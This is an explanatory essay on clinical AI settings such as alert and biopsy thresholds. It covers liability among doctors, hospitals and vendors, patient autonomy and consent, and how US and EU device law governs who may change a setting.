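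Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the related term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Unlike a liability sink, which concerns who gets sued, a moral crumple zone can exist even if nobody sues. If the hospital investigates Thursday night, correctly finds that the doctor failed to examine her patient, and sends her on a sepsis course, the threshold will still be 35 and the next doctor will not know about it either.

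Experiments with mock jurors suggest how the public would judge such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after a treatment decision. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged physicians more favourably for following advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, rather than following it, brought no similar benefit.

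In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed an abnormality, and were more likely to side with the patient if AI had found it than if AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more forgiving of radiologists who had disagreed with it. The participants responded individually to short written cases, so the results may not carry over to a jury that hears days of evidence and argues about it.

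Neither experiment tested an alert suppressed by a raised threshold. But if jurors reacted the same way, they would judge the doctor more harshly for Monday, when she disregarded a warning, than for Thursday. Raising the threshold would then leave septic patients worse off, while the hospital and its doctors would have fewer ignored alerts that they might have to explain in court.

### The American Medical Association's allocation of duties

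On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) released an issue brief on liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one side cover the other's losses from a claim.

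An earlier AMA framework, from 13 October, gives a more general test for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The test also works well for the sepsis alert, which is a simpler tool. Whoever raised the threshold had authority and control over it, could have found out how many cases it would miss, and could have prevented some of the harm with one message to the ward. The doctor had none of these powers over the threshold, but she did have them over her decision not to examine the patient.

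In November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, adopted a policy of lobbying for new laws. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, and would require AI companies to carry adequate insurance. They would also make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors from AI products they require physicians to use. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation.

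This would relieve the bind that Medical Protection describes, but it could go too far. If a law protected doctors whether they followed or rejected AI advice, no matter how carefully they had considered it, they would have much less reason to consider it carefully. The AMA also represents physicians, so it has an interest in how the question is settled. Some people involved in its work place more responsibility on the physician. One speaker at a 2025 AMA panel said that physicians using AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics.

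Protection against defective products might not help the doctor on Thursday, because the sepsis software was not defective. It calculated the score correctly and withheld the alert as the hospital had configured it to. The proposal on required use fits her case better, since she could not opt out of the hospital's threshold. Much would depend on whether a court regarded the missing alert as an error by the AI product or a decision by the hospital.

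### Negligence and product liability in the UK

English law has two main routes to compensation. In negligence, the patient has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. According to Phillips, courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, which Medical Protection calls a gap in the law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that advises on law and technology, said in a 2026 consultation that the Act would apply to AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not to AI on its own. European legislators are extending their product liability rules to cover AI, and the Law Commission plans to review the position in England and Wales.

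Medical Protection wants reform to protect health professionals whose decisions AI has influenced. Phillips adds that liability without proof of carelessness is appealing because many people think it impossible to establish what caused the harm when the chain of AI suppliers is complicated. Even if product liability covered software, however, it would be of little use to the patient on Thursday, because the supplier could reply that the hospital had changed the threshold. In a negligence claim, a court can examine the conduct of everyone involved. Phillips suggests that a hospital's procurement staff may owe patients and doctors a duty to assess and monitor an AI tool, and that a court could fault both a hospital that deployed it badly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness.

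Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis. The doctor on Thursday could try to find experts who would have been reassured by the lack of an alert. A court might well ask whether that reassurance was logical for a feverish, confused patient when the alert was known to miss cases. Berz notes that English courts have been willing to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology even when the chance of serious harm was small.

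The hospital would have a harder case to answer. Courts weigh the size of the risk and the seriousness of the harm against the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. Raising the threshold might be defensible if false alerts were keeping nurses from sicker patients, but not telling anyone about the change is much harder to defend, because sepsis can kill and a message to the ward would have taken a few minutes.

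The patient would first have to find out that the threshold had changed. If the hospital kept no record of the change, Berz argues, a court could draw an inference against the hospital, because a defendant should not benefit from the absence of information it controlled. But this inference helps only a patient who already suspects that something is missing, and he could not learn from his notes or his doctor that the alert would have fired three days earlier without the change.

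English courts have not yet developed a body of case law applying these principles to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers do not know exactly what standard they must meet. Phillips points out that courts take account of professional bodies' guidance when deciding what is reasonable. Those bodies could therefore influence the standard now, for instance by stating that a reasonable hospital tells its staff before changing an alert threshold.

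## Patient autonomy and the values built into settings

If the invented hospital had told its staff about the new sepsis threshold, the doctor would have regained some control over her decisions, but patients would still have had no say in how the hospital weighed a missed infection against a false alarm. Whether they should have a say depends on what patient autonomy requires and on what the setting controls.

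Patient autonomy means that patients make informed choices based on their own values, and clinicians try to support it through shared decision-making. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) describes this as a process in which the clinician explains the illness and the options, the patient explains what matters to her, and together they look for the option that fits best.

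A patient can be satisfied, do well and sign a consent form without having made an informed choice. Suppose a woman has a breast biopsy because a computer program recommended it. The staff are kind, the result is benign, and she goes home happy. The form she signed listed bleeding and infection as risks, but nobody told her that her chance of cancer was 12%, or that she could reasonably have waited for another scan. With that information, she might have declined the biopsy and later found out that she had cancer, which would have been a bad outcome but one that followed from her own choice.

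### The argument against a fixed, hidden threshold

In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kathleen Creel and two colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* on diagnostic AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that reads mammograms usually calculates a probability of cancer, and a threshold converts it into a recommendation.
2. As the threshold formula shows, choosing that threshold means weighing missed cancers against false alarms.
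3. Patients weigh these differently. Some would do almost anything to avoid a missed cancer, while others most want to avoid unnecessary surgery.
4. A single threshold therefore imposes someone else's values on many patients. If the program hides the probability, neither the patient nor her doctor can correct for this.

That someone is often a programmer, according to *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), Stanford HAI's article about the commentary.

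The argument depends most on the third step. If nearly every patient would want a biopsy once her risk reached somewhere between 8% and 10%, a fixed threshold of 9% would rarely matter. The commentary does not measure how much patients' thresholds differ.

Radiologists also recall patients without asking how they feel about false alarms, so the problem is older than AI. But a program's threshold is a number that people can inspect and change, while a radiologist may not be able to state hers. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that AI gives people an opportunity to state values that doctors have often left unspoken.

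### Two patients with the same risk

Ruth and Maria, two invented patients, each have a 12% chance of breast cancer. Ruth's mother died of the disease, and Ruth would accept a biopsy if her cancer risk were 5%. Maria had a bad infection after an earlier biopsy and would accept another only if her risk were above 25%. The program uses a cut-off of 10%, so it recommends a biopsy for both.

The table counts one unnecessary biopsy as one unit of harm. Each threshold then implies how bad a missed cancer is.

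| | Ruth | Maria | The program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a biopsy | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Harm of a missed cancer | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Expected harm of a biopsy (88% × 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expected harm of no biopsy (12% × harm of a missed cancer) | 2.28 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

Given their own values, Ruth should have the biopsy and Maria should not. No single cut-off gives the right recommendation for both, because the system would recommend a biopsy to both women at any cut-off up to 12% and to neither at any higher one.

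Maria can still decline the biopsy, provided her doctor tells her that the risk is only 12%. Ruth would be worse off if her risk were 7%, because she would want a biopsy but the program would not recommend one, and she would probably never learn that there was a decision to make.

An approximate probability can still be useful. Birch and Creel warn that a single figure can look more precise than it is, especially if the training data were limited or unrepresentative, and they suggest a range may be better. If the women's risk were anywhere between 8% and 18%, Ruth should still have the biopsy and Maria still should not.

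### Three designs

Stanford HAI compares three ways to use the probability. With the first, a fixed threshold, the doctor sees that the program recommends a biopsy but not the 12% or the 10%.

In the second design, the program sets a threshold for each patient. Ruth and Maria fill in a questionnaire before their scans. One question might be whether they would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. The program then recommends a biopsy to Ruth but not to Maria. However, no doctor checks the result, and if Maria's sister develops breast cancer the following month, the program will keep using a threshold that Maria may no longer want.

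The third design gives the doctor the probability along with the recommendation. She can then discuss the 12% with each woman and take into account what she knows of the women's wishes.

According to Stanford HAI, patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University in St Louis rejected designs that left the doctor out and preferred variants of the third design. *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021) describes this research as a survey and also includes groups affiliated with Johns Hopkins University. Most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a person or a program might hide uncertainty about their scan from them, or deal with it without considering their preferences.

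These answers are clearer about keeping a doctor involved than about personal thresholds. Members of advocacy groups may also have firmer views than most patients.

The commentary is more favourable to personalised AI than Stanford HAI's summary suggests. Birch and Creel also support letting the program make a personalised recommendation that a doctor who has read the scan can overturn. This might serve Maria better than the third design if her doctor is rushed or tends to assume that every patient shares the doctor's own priorities. The commentary does not test which arrangement leads to decisions that patients would endorse.

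### Objections to personal thresholds

People's stated preferences can depend on how they are asked. Maria might respond differently to "a 12% chance of cancer" and "an 88% chance that this is harmless". More formal methods have the same weakness. In one of them, the standard gamble, a patient imagines choosing between living some years in imperfect health and taking a gamble. If she wins, she lives those years in good health, and if she loses, she dies. The researcher varies the odds until she has no preference between the two options, and those odds measure how she values the imperfect health.

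Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) note in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that such methods take time, are sensitive to framing and miss some of the complexity of real decisions. Researchers can survey a population instead, but applying the average to Maria again substitutes other people's values for hers.

An unstable preference is a problem only if it could change the decision. If Ruth's threshold varies between 3% and 8% depending on how she is asked, she should have the biopsy either way. If another patient's threshold varies between 8% and 20%, her doctor can tell her the decision is close and give her time to think. A fixed cut-off of 10% would leave her just as uncertain but conceal that the decision was close. Some patients have no preference at all, and Birch and Creel accept that these patients need a sensible default.

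The second objection is that screening programmes need common rules to plan their work and treat patients alike. Suppose 1,000 women have a risk between 5% and 10%, averaging 7%, and 300 of them choose Ruth's threshold. The programme has to do 300 more biopsies, which find about 21 cancers. If its clinics can do 60 biopsies a week, the extra biopsies are five weeks' work, and women at higher risk may have to wait longer.

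This is a good reason to limit how far a patient can lower her threshold, but not to stop Maria from raising hers, since that frees an appointment for someone else. A programme could set a common default threshold, let women decline a biopsy when their risk is below their own threshold, and offer biopsies at lower risks as far as its capacity allows.

The objection is stronger for a sepsis alert, which mainly determines where a nurse goes next. A patient who insisted on an alert at a 1% risk would take the nurse away from sicker people. Patients should influence the alert threshold as a group, through how the hospital governs its settings.

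Clinicians also lack time for these conversations. Discussing values for ten minutes with each of 10,000 women in a screening programme would take about 1,670 hours. But most of the women will have a risk so low that no reasonable preference would justify a biopsy. If only 200 have a risk at which their values could change the decision, the conversations would take about 33 hours. Macri and Roberts offer clinicians a guide to such conversations and advise them to discuss only the values that matter to the particular patient. They had not yet tested the guide in practice.

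The most troubling objection to personal thresholds is that they could widen inequality. Maria's 25% may reflect a considered view of biopsies, or she may be unable to afford one or to lose a day's pay. If a questionnaire records only the number, no one can tell which reason lies behind it, and poorer women could end up with more missed cancers. Distrust may have a similar effect. RSNA, a North American radiology society, reports on a mammography survey in which Hispanic and non-Hispanic Black patients were significantly more worried about AI bias and data privacy, which probably made them less willing to accept AI.

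A doctor who asks Maria why she wants to avoid a biopsy can sometimes help with the cost or the time off work. A hospital could also compare the thresholds that different groups of patients choose. If poorer women consistently choose higher thresholds, the hospital should look for obstacles to care before attributing the difference to personal preference.

### "Computer knows best"

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made a related argument about treatment in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology. This IBM program sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. That ranking suits a patient who wants to live as long as possible, but someone with a terminal illness may care more about comfort. McDougall feared that such systems would bring paternalism back in another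 form, after doctors had spent decades moving away from the idea that they know best.

McDougall thought that being free to reject the top-ranked treatment still left patients with too small a role, because they could only react to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. She wanted "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's goals. She also thought such systems could improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask about those goals.

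The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked its potential to personalise medicine, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall replied that she saw both risks and opportunities in these systems.

Di Nucci's last point is strong, since evidence that a treatment prolongs survival doesn't oblige anyone to choose it. But a green label adds the judgment that survival matters more than side effects, which a table of both would leave to the patient. The experiments on AI advice described earlier also suggest that doctors do not always keep advice separate from decisions.

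Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, distinguish a patient's decisional autonomy, which concerns how she reaches a decision, from her practical autonomy, which concerns whether she can act on it. They argue that how Watson presented its results might affect her decisional autonomy, while how it produced its knowledge might affect her practical autonomy.

They also propose measuring such effects by "value-congruence", the extent to which patients' choices match their stated values. Researchers already use this measure to study decision aids for patients. If Ruth and Maria both had biopsies, only Ruth's choice would be congruent. A hospital could compare the three designs on this measure, which would tell it more about autonomy than a satisfaction survey, although the measure still relies on stated preferences.

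The values in a system may be financial as well as medical. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Goldberg and colleagues, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends watchful waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but neither was based on what the man wanted.

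An organisation can change the priorities reflected in a language model's advice just by changing its instructions. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this with the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear growth hormone deficiency. The boy might think two years of daily injections worthwhile for a possible gain of 2 cm, while his doctor might think the likely benefit too small. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same case and instructed it to respond once as the doctor, once as the insurance company and once as the boy's parents.

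Goldberg and colleagues propose a label that would show how a system resolves such conflicts. Testers would give the system cases in which values clash and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. In one case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses nutritional supplements. Of the clinicians asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also divided.

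Such a label could help a hospital avoid a system that consistently favors insurers. It would be less useful to Maria, because her preferences may differ from those of most patients. The hospital would also have to repeat the tests after changing the system's instructions.

### What consent can and cannot do

Consent works best when somebody proposes a procedure. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. On that reasoning, Maria's doctor should tell her that she could wait for another scan. He should probably also tell her that her risk is 12%, since she has said it matters to her.

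But consent cannot help Ruth when her risk is 7%, because nobody has proposed anything for her to accept or refuse. She needs information before the scan. The programme could explain that it recommends a biopsy when the risk is 10% or higher, that some women below that level have cancer, and that she can ask for her own estimated risk.

Hospitals cannot usefully explain every setting to every patient. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends telling patients who object to language models whether one "materially contributes" to their care, for instance to a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. A similar test for settings would be whether knowing about one could give a reasonable patient grounds to choose differently. She would probably want to know that no radiologist will read her mammogram if it scores low, or that no physician will check her prescription renewal before it reaches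 the pharmacy. She has much less use for knowing how long a ward mutes repeated sepsis alerts, though she does need the hospital to choose that period well.

Consent does not make a badly chosen setting acceptable. A patient who agrees that "AI may assist in your care" has not agreed to whatever threshold the hospital later chooses. In the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one participant worried that clinicians might use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto patients.

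### What patients want to know

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 patients. They were mostly enthusiastic about AI but wanted to be able to opt out if they felt strongly. They also wanted to evaluate the reasons for a recommendation and correct it if it was wrong, and they expected their doctors to protect them from the software's mistakes. They were not typical patients, since 93% were white and 45% had worked in healthcare or health science. None reported any experience of AI in their own care.

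For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Amann, Vayena and colleagues interviewed stroke survivors, relatives and clinicians in Germany and Switzerland. Most were positive about medical AI, but they raised questions about patients' rights to be informed and to take part in decisions. Some warned that clinicians might be less likely to challenge a system they regarded as an adviser.

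Both sets of interviews took place before the spring of 2020, and many patients still have no settled opinion. *Opinions and Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Care Delivery* (Dontchos, Dodelzon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed breast imaging patients at eight US practices. Radiology Business' *Most women have yet to form an opinion about breast imaging AI* reports that 3,532 people responded and that 43% to 51% gave neutral answers to most of the general questions about AI in healthcare. Asked whether using AI for medical tasks was a bad idea, 25% agreed and 28% disagreed.

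People with no opinion on AI in general may still object to a particular use of it. In the survey RSNA describes, fewer than 5% of patients were comfortable with AI alone interpreting their screening mammogram. This is much stronger evidence that patients want a radiologist involved than that they want to know the AI's cut-off.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* reviewed studies in which some patients thought AI could cause needless anxiety by telling them too much about their health. A screening service could therefore tell every woman whether AI was used and whether a radiologist read her scan, and offer the probability to anyone who wants it. The letter has to include this offer, because otherwise Ruth wouldn't know there was a probability to ask for.

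### Declining AI or asking for a human

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons were that physicians help patients form preferences and act on them, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about how AI in healthcare will affect society.

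*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020) accepts that patients have this right but rejects the argument that bases it on their rational interests. If the right depended on having a rational concern, someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The criticism is fair, since patients can generally refuse treatment without giving a reason their doctor finds convincing.

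Refusing AI differs from refusing treatment because the patient still wants care and the hospital has to provide it another way. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that the right to refuse AI means little without a clinically reasonable alternative.

The extra work that alternative creates depends on how many people choose it. Suppose AI has reduced the number of readings in a screening programme from 200 to 110 per 100 women. If 5% of the women decline AI and get two human readings each, the total rises to 114.5, which is easily manageable. If half decline, it rises to 155. The alternative may also become harder to provide over time. Some respondents to the PEG-AI survey wondered whether patients would still have a meaningful choice once AI was standard and radiologists had lost the skill or were no longer available.

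*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that the clinician find out what the patient objects to, work out which uses of the model the hospital can safely avoid, and explain the consequences, such as a slower review. It also holds that refusal should not lead to worse care, but does not necessarily oblige a hospital to run a complete parallel service without AI. These two principles can conflict, because a slow review is worse care for some patients.

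A patient may prefer to keep the AI and have its result checked. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue for a right to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a physician. A second opinion from another AI system might show that Maria's risk was really 6% or 30%. It would not help her if it confirmed the 12% and applied the same cut-off, because she disagrees with the cut-off.

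That requires Maria to have a doctor who can see the probability and depart from the recommendation. A doctor who sees only "biopsy recommended" can listen to her, but he has little to add to what the program has already told her.

### What the law requires

Patients in Europe have few explicit rights over the use of AI in their care. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a general right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions. But according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether patients' right to adequate information obliges health professionals to disclose each use of AI. A proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights, described in *Guiding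 Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, would fill part of this gap with a right to avoid automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

In the UK, a patient who distrusts AI can refuse the treatment it recommends. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement in the implementation of artificial intelligence in a clinical pathway* finds it less clear whether she can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a sample she has already given. The law has traditionally let professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to offer. Maria's right to decline a biopsy is therefore much more secure than any right Ruth has to demand one.

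Some US states require healthcare providers to disclose certain uses of AI. Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human. They are exempt if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A Texas doctor would have to tell Maria that AI had helped to assess her scan, but neither law would require him to tell her that the AI's cut-off was 10%.

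## What the law says about who may change a setting

Who may choose or change an AI's cut-off depends mainly on medical device law, which regulates products through the companies that make them. A hospital that alters a product too much can take on the maker's legal duties, such as testing the product and reporting accidents. Laws that make doctors disclose their use of AI do not control who may set the cut-off. Liability to an injured patient is a separate matter, and the law on it is often unclear. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for errors by AI.

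Suppose the supplier of the invented hospital's sepsis software lets customers choose any alert threshold from 20 to 40. The hospital's move from 25 to 35 is within that range, but a move to 60 would not be.

### United States: what counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains where the agency draws the line. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

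- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

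The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate. A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff is also a device, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. It also notes that people who rely on automation may fail to act because nothing prompted them, which is part of what went wrong for the doctor on Thursday night.

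A simpler flag can be exempt. The FDA's example is software that warns a doctor about low potassium when she prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that low potassium makes more dangerous. The laboratory or a clinician sets the range of normal results in advance. If the software meets the other conditions, a hospital can change that range without involving the FDA.

Some settings can change whether the FDA regulates a product as a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. A hospital that could choose the prediction period from a menu might therefore turn unregulated software into a regulated device without altering the model.

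Software may also fail the third condition if it displays one recommendation instead of a list of options. However, the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Removing a refusal rule could also turn software into a medical device. The exemption covers software for health professionals, so software that gives treatment recommendations to patients is a device. The guidance's examples include a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. If a pharmacy's chatbot handles only opening hours and refuses questions about doses, removing the refusal rule could give it a medical purpose. The FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone under other policies, and much depends on what the company says its product is for.

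### What a manufacturer may change

A manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For devices in the most demanding approval process, a wider range of changes needs authorization. The manufacturer can make minor changes under its own quality procedures if it records them.

Since December 2022, federal law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include three parts: a description of the changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

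The sepsis supplier might propose to recalculate its default threshold every year. Its plan could require the new default to catch at least 60% of cases in data from several hospitals, with a specificity of at least 85%. If a new threshold met both standards and the supplier followed the rest of the plan, the supplier could release the update without another application. It could not use the plan to introduce a threshold that caught only 55% of cases.

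The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what happens when a manufacturer departs from its plan. A significant change will probably need a new application. Selling the altered device without one can break federal law, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale. The 2024 edition also covers software that updates itself, so an alert could adjust its threshold within authorized limits without anyone approving each adjustment at the time.

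The same edition recommends telling users that a device has a change plan, that updates may alter its performance, and how they will learn of those updates. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 edition also covers labelling and changes that still need a new application. These recommendations should help a hospital learn about a supplier's update, but they do not ensure that the hospital tells a nurse on the night shift about it.

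### Why hospital changes can escape FDA review

Change control plans are for manufacturers. A hospital that moves its threshold from 25 to 35 with a control the supplier provides is using the product as designed, so the change will not normally need a new FDA application. Altering the software to move the threshold to 60 would be harder to describe as ordinary use.

Software that a hospital builds itself may escape review for a different reason. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make or alter solely for use in their own practice, and from notifying the FDA before using them. Whether this exemption covers a large hospital group is debatable. In any case, the FDA mostly learns about products when companies apply to sell them. A hospital could therefore build a sepsis alert that matches the FDA's description of a device and change its threshold every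 month without the agency seeing the alert or the changes.

The FDA's authority also does not extend to medical practice. The agency can judge whether an alert is safe and effective for its stated purpose, but it does not manage a ward or decide which patients a nurse should see first. A hospital's choice of threshold affects both the running of the ward and the order in which nurses see patients.

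Even when the FDA reviews a product, it mainly sees evidence about average performance. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish this from information about each decision as the software makes it, such as its confidence and the reasons for its action. They argue that if regulators require only evidence about average performance, their records will describe the system as its developer tested it, while the system in use may behave differently. Their argument is about prescribing agents, but it also applies to a sepsis alert that a hospital has adjusted since the supplier's tests.

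### What H.R. 238 would change

Federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for certain drugs. H.R. 238, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe them. According to LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB238*, state law would have to authorize the AI to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize the technology.

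H.R. 238 would affect settings mainly through its FDA authorization requirement. In Utah's renewal pilot, Doctronic could arguably change its escalation thresholds without amending its agreement with the state. If a company had to obtain FDA authorization under the bill, a significant change to such a threshold would need either a new application or an authorized change plan. The threshold could therefore get more scrutiny than it does in Utah, even though the bill would also remove the need for a human prescriber. The bill does not set a confidence cut-off, require a clinician to review difficult cases, or say who would be liable for a harmful prescription.

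LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when they wrote their paper, so the bill would not immediately put AI prescribers in every state. The bill, formally the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, was introduced on 7 January 2025. At the end of August 2026, the legislation-tracking website Modern Action still listed its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

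### European Union: when a hospital becomes the provider

In the EU, clinical AI can come under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a device in a way that may affect the device's compliance with the law. Changing the device's intended purpose can have the same result. Choosing a threshold of 35 from the supplier's menu should not affect compliance or change the intended purpose, but rewriting the software to allow 60 might do both, especially if the alert then detected only patients who were already critically ill.

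The AI Act defines a system's *provider* as the organization that develops it, or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and a *deployer* as an organization that uses it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks products against EU rules. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

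Three articles matter most for settings. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For a sepsis alert, the duty to help people understand those limits matters more than the power to reverse an output, because there may be no alert to reverse if the threshold has been raised.

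Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk. If the instructions allow thresholds from 20 to 40, the hospital can raise the threshold from 25 to 35 without asking the provider. However, if it does not tell the clinicians responsible for oversight about the change, it has arguably failed to give them the support that Article 26 requires.

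Under Article 25, a hospital becomes the provider, and takes on responsibility for the product, if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Broadly, this means a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's purpose. The supplier planned for the move to 35, so it remains the provider. A move to 60 might make the hospital the provider of the altered system. The supplier would then stop being the provider of that version but would normally still have to cooperate and share information.

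The same article covers a refusal rule that changes a system's purpose. A hospital may become the provider if it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk medical one, but would not if it only made the chatbot's refusals more polite.

Hospitals can also make devices for their own patients under an exemption in the Medical Device Regulation. They must have a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, explain why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, and review how the device performs in use. Because no notified body normally assesses such devices, they may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. An in-house sepsis score could therefore face less outside scrutiny than a purchased one, even though the hospital would have chosen both the model and the threshold.

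### When the European duties begin

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

There are now two deadlines under the Act: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so most clinical AI has until August 2028. *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, confirms this date for AI in medical devices and diagnostic tests.

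A few clinical systems may face the earlier date because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), discussing the European Parliament's proposed amendments, also notes that Annex III may cover some medical devices. A hospital buying triage software should therefore ask which date the supplier is working to and why.

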